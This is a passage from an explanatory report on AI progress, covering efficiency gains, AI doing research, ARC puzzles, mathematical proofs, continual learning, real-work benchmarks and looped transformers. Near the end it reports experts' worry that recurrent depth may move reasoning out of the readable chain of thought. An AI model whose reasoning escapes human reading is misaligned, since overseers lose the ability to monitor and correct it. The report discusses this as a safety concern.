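Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, thinks it is a mistake to combine all the gains into a single yearly rate. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule, better network designs and training algorithms have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018. He treats better data separately, along with changes that let models handle long texts. He puts reinforcement learning on reasoning in another category because it lets a model do something new, which "efficiency" describes poorly.

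He also suspects double-counting in the figure of about 4-fold a year that Amodei gave in 2025. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys more chips, and the extra connections cut this to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, they might call that a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but outsiders who count the new chips as extra compute have already included that gain. Such software tuning is also limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's peak speed.

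As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the roughly 600-fold saving might consist of:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes chose these factors because they seemed plausible, and other combinations would also multiply to 600. Still, his example shows how several modest causes can produce a large saving without a long series of discoveries. His low figure for algorithms leaves out reasoning, long contexts and better data, which he puts in other categories. A developer with none of these would be years behind, so the low figure isn't evidence that new methods hardly matter.

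### Compute also pays for the search

New methods also depend on compute, because researchers have to test them. In small tests, researchers can miss a good method, since a gain that grows with scale looks modest in a small model. Small tests can also make a bad method look good. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

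Some methods work only with a large model. Reinforcement learning on reasoning would probably have achieved very little with GPT-2, because it would almost never have produced a right answer to reward. The gains from reasoning models therefore came partly from the compute that had already made their base models good enough for the method to work.

So cheaper compute should bring some new methods as well as larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes from the same evidence that attempts to restrict progress in methods are unlikely to work unless they also restrict compute. But while compute lets researchers try more ideas, they still have to come up with them. Companies with similar budgets get very different results, and according to Epoch AI's article, models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

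AI systems now do part of this research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time they took, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads.

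Two other findings suggest the same trend. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of people working on OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. The share of working days on which they added very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

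If AI can do research, compute becomes a supply of researchers, and a more efficient model provides more of them on the same chips. Tadepalli asks whether this could keep progress accelerating with no new chips and no extra staff. It requires each doubling of research effort to more than double the work AI can do per unit of compute. In recent data, efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale:

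0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

A result above 1 meets the condition, though the 95% range runs from 0.45 to 2.52. AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the inputs are too uncertain to treat that figure as a forecast. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency gains, which is also where the estimates in the table disagree most.

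Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training the next model, so a shortage of chips could stop the acceleration even if both conditions held.

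## Which abilities are said to need a new architecture, and how have those predictions fared?

By late 2026, language models could do most of the specific things that well-known sceptics had said they couldn't. They solved puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, and one helped prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. They were still worse than people at open-ended office work, and in one test they learned little from practice. No developer has credited a new architecture for the progress, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a modified transformer.

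### Unfamiliar puzzles

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can achieve one with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. To do that he made ARC, a set of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. He expected language models to keep failing at these puzzles however large they became, because he thought they mostly retrieve patterns they have already seen.

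Chollet's prediction that more pretraining would hardly help held for years. According to his December 2024 account of the results, scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more compute, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. But o3 was a reasoning model, so as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the breakthrough required a new method but not a new architecture.

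Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, then published harder puzzles. It reported that the best of 1,455 teams in its 2025 contest scored 24% on the second version. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), narrowed the objection to the claim that reasoning in the leading models "remains fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". On this view, a model can reason well only about subjects its training covered.

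The third version, which ARC Prize announced in March 2026, tests that idea more directly. Its simple games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then plan a way to win. People can solve every game. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best models scored less than half a percent. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra almost completed the test.

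| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | A different harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that gives a model its inputs and carries out its actions. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The Claude Opus 5 result comes from Strands Agents, which makes the harness that Opus 5 used.

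So a good part of the apparent lack of ability was a lack of memory, which ordinary software could supply. That doesn't explain the rise from 0.4% to 62.7% within the standard harness. Practice on similar games may account for some of that rise, but OpenAI hasn't published what Astra was trained on.

ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could win. It had tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concedes that its expectation was wrong, except for systems that search by brute force.

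Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes the company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and a definite end.

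### Compounding errors and world models

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a short calculation from his talks in 2023. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then:

(1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer is almost never right. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

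The calculation assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose instead that a model that has gone off course has a chance c of getting back at each token. The share of the time it spends on course then settles at:

c ÷ (c + e)

If c is 1% and e is still 0.1%, that share is 91%, however long the answer gets. Training a model to reason raises c, because the model learns to check its work. Outside checks raise c further, as Lean did for the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

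Errors still build up on long tasks that lack such a check. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AI agents could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. If the chance of failure is the same every hour, it is about 7%, and an agent would complete a 40-hour task only 5% of the time. LeCun's formula may therefore describe agents fairly well at any given moment. But he was wrong to think that e couldn't fall, since agents reached the three-hour mark eight months before most forecasters expected.

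LeCun's other argument concerns the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns a world model, largely from video, and uses it to predict the result of each possible action. It would predict an abstract description of that result, not every pixel. In an interview that year, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

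It is much easier to answer questions about a table than to clear it, and the better test is whether a model can predict the results of its own actions in an unfamiliar environment. Astra did this in the ARC games. It used its own shorthand to record the rules it had discovered, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and planned its moves from them. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote one program to simulate the guards in a maze and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

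That is a world model in LeCun's sense, though Astra built it from symbols and for a small grid with exact rules. It isn't much evidence about whether a language model could learn how cloth folds or how a crowd moves, which LeCun wants models to learn from video.

### New mathematics

Some sceptics hold that a language model can only recombine what people have already written, so it can't discover anything. Many researchers seem to have had similar doubts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, in which the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

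Results on FrontierMath were the first sign that this forecast was too slow. Models scored 2% at the end of 2024 (24% with o3), about 40% a year later and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on the hardest tier. But every question on the test has a known answer, so a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model can find something new. Todd himself expected a gap between answering such questions and making new discoveries, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

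OpenAI released two results about prime numbers along with Astra. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that distance to 240. The first result, obtained with Astra's help, lowered it to 186. The second improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

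On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too, using computer checks.

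The proof shows that these models can produce new results. Even if it only recombines known techniques, people prove theorems that way too, and no one had found this combination in 167 years.

The proof is weaker evidence about models working alone. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach until near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean could also reject every wrong step, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem.

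### Learning after training

Believers in scale often cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton doesn't think language models are a good example of it. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn to imitate what people would say, but have no goal in the world and don't find out what happens as a result of their actions. He called the approach a dead end and expects agents that learn continually from their own experience to overtake it.

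Reinforcement learning on reasoning partly answers this. A model that has to make a program pass its tests does have a goal, and the tests show whether it succeeded. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver supported their case for learning from experience with a similar example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more. This suggests that Sutton was right about how much experience matters but too pessimistic about starting from a model that imitates people.

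The model's parameters still don't change while customers use it, so by default it starts each new job with nothing retained from the last one. In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that this is the main obstacle to AI replacing employees, who become useful by absorbing context and learning from small failures. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes.

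Developers have mostly responded by improving how models keep notes. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search all of the earlier windows. Models have also become much better at using very long texts. On OpenAI's test of finding particular items in texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. The ARC scores show how much memory can help within a single task.

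It seems to help much less across repeated attempts. Epoch AI tested this in July 2026 with Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game. Each agent plays the game ten times and writes notes as it goes. The first eight games are for learning, and the agent's score is the better result from the last two. Epoch AI reports that the agents improved little. When the researchers then gave them all the advice an experienced player could think of, the agents completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives.

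The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because an expert's advice should have helped a great deal if the agents' only problem had been poor notes. The agents may be unable to turn advice into good play, which is close to Patel's point about the saxophone, or the game may be hard for them for some unrelated reason. Epoch AI published these results before Astra was released.

Developers could instead let the parameters keep changing. The standard difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites what it has learned as it adjusts to new material. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Google researchers proposed one remedy, a design in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly, so that learning new material need not erase the old. They tested it on models far smaller than the leading ones.

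Frequent new releases also partly make up for models not learning on the job. In October, Epoch AI reported that within six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Every user gets that improvement at once, but a new release won't have learned how a particular office likes its reports.

### Good scores and ordinary work

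Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he doubted that it would transform everything.

Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the world, and another who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. He thinks today's models resemble the first student, because developers train them heavily on whatever the tests measure. If he is right, models will keep setting records on tests while disappointing the people who use them. He didn't say that the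 remedy must be a new architecture.

The ARC games are some evidence against Sutskever's view, since Astra learned their rules in fewer moves than people needed. But his complaint is about the total amount of practice, and nobody counts the games and puzzles that a model practised on during training. Tests of ordinary work give him more support.

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI models to do parts of his job, and they failed every task. One task was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model, and Claude Code produced a page that worked but was full of factual errors. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at this task on the first try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027, Epoch AI reported.

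Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested this on a larger scale. They gave six models 11 kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Three weeks later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested their successors and four other models. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, met the standard for an employee.

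The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar result from Artificial Analysis, whose test imitates projects that last for weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and transcripts to read. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. A model can score this low and still meet most of the requirements. If it meets each of ten independent requirements 70% of the time, it will meet all ten only about 3% of the time. But an employer who has to find and fix the three it misses on average may not save much time.

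Even a high score would leave some doubt about whether AI could take over a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) looked at three tests of paid digital work and found their tasks too neat and self-contained to show that it could.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. OpenAI's own figures fit this description. Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. However, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, so models are improving quickly on open-ended tasks too.

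One fairly simple explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, and a program can score a proof but not a research plan. If that is the cause, better ways of judging open-ended work should narrow the gap without replacing the transformer architecture. If models instead fail because they can't learn on the job, more training beforehand may not be enough. Epoch AI's results don't show which explanation is right. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and finds its remaining weaknesses hard to describe, because they are no longer simple errors.

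### Have developers left the transformer?

Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic hasn't published the design of its Claude models, including the one behind the Riemann proof. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't describe its architecture.

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Latent Space, which had early access to Astra, calls it "lightly looped", and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks the report is very likely true.

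Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped one passes each token through its stack of blocks more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, has 22 blocks and runs through them twice, so each token gets 44 steps of processing. Its parameters take up less memory than those of a model with 44 separate blocks, but it does as much arithmetic and needs as large a KV cache.

Looping seems to help with reasoning more than with knowledge. In experiments that Raschka describes, it improved answers to multi-step mathematics problems but hardly changed the number of facts a model could store. This makes sense, because a model stores facts in its parameters and looping adds no parameters.

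The known gains from looping are small. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study, compared looped and ordinary models with the same compute per token, the same number of parameters and similar KV caches. Looping cut the training compute needed for a given loss by an estimated 6.8% to 18%. Leading developers' training compute grows fivefold a year, so two to six weeks of that growth would give them the same gain. By contrast, the transformer cut the compute needed at least 20-fold when it arrived.

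Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of computation in Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Any looping must therefore be modest. Raschka attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training recipes and data. Looping also keeps attention and every other basic part of the transformer, and the idea dates from 2018, so it belongs with mixture-of-experts as a modification of the old architecture. Its effect on safety worries people more than its effect on ability. Some experts fear that it will move reasoning out of the written chain of thought, where people can read it, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

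Developers of open models have gone a little further. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaced attention in three quarters of its layers with an operation that works more like a recurrent network, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also use mostly recurrent-style layers. Both keep some ordinary attention. The main purpose of these changes is to process long texts with less compute, which doesn't by itself add an ability that transformers lacked.

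### How the forecasters did

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everybody had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted well.

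Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but they were also too low. In August 2025 he expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they passed that within months. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models scored 53% a year before that.

He gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. Progress tends to follow a logarithmic scale, on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has just begun to rise may soon be high.

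Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for tests of software repair and computer use were also fairly close. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where models beat the median forecast by 20 points. Todd and Epoch AI looked at different groups and questions, but together their findings suggest that people predict benchmark scores reasonably well for the next year and underestimate them for the years after that.

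In March 2025, Todd based his case for rapid progress on pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for agents. He expected all four to keep working until 2028. So far they have, and he hasn't had to add a new architecture to the list. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on GDP or employment, and so far it hasn't.
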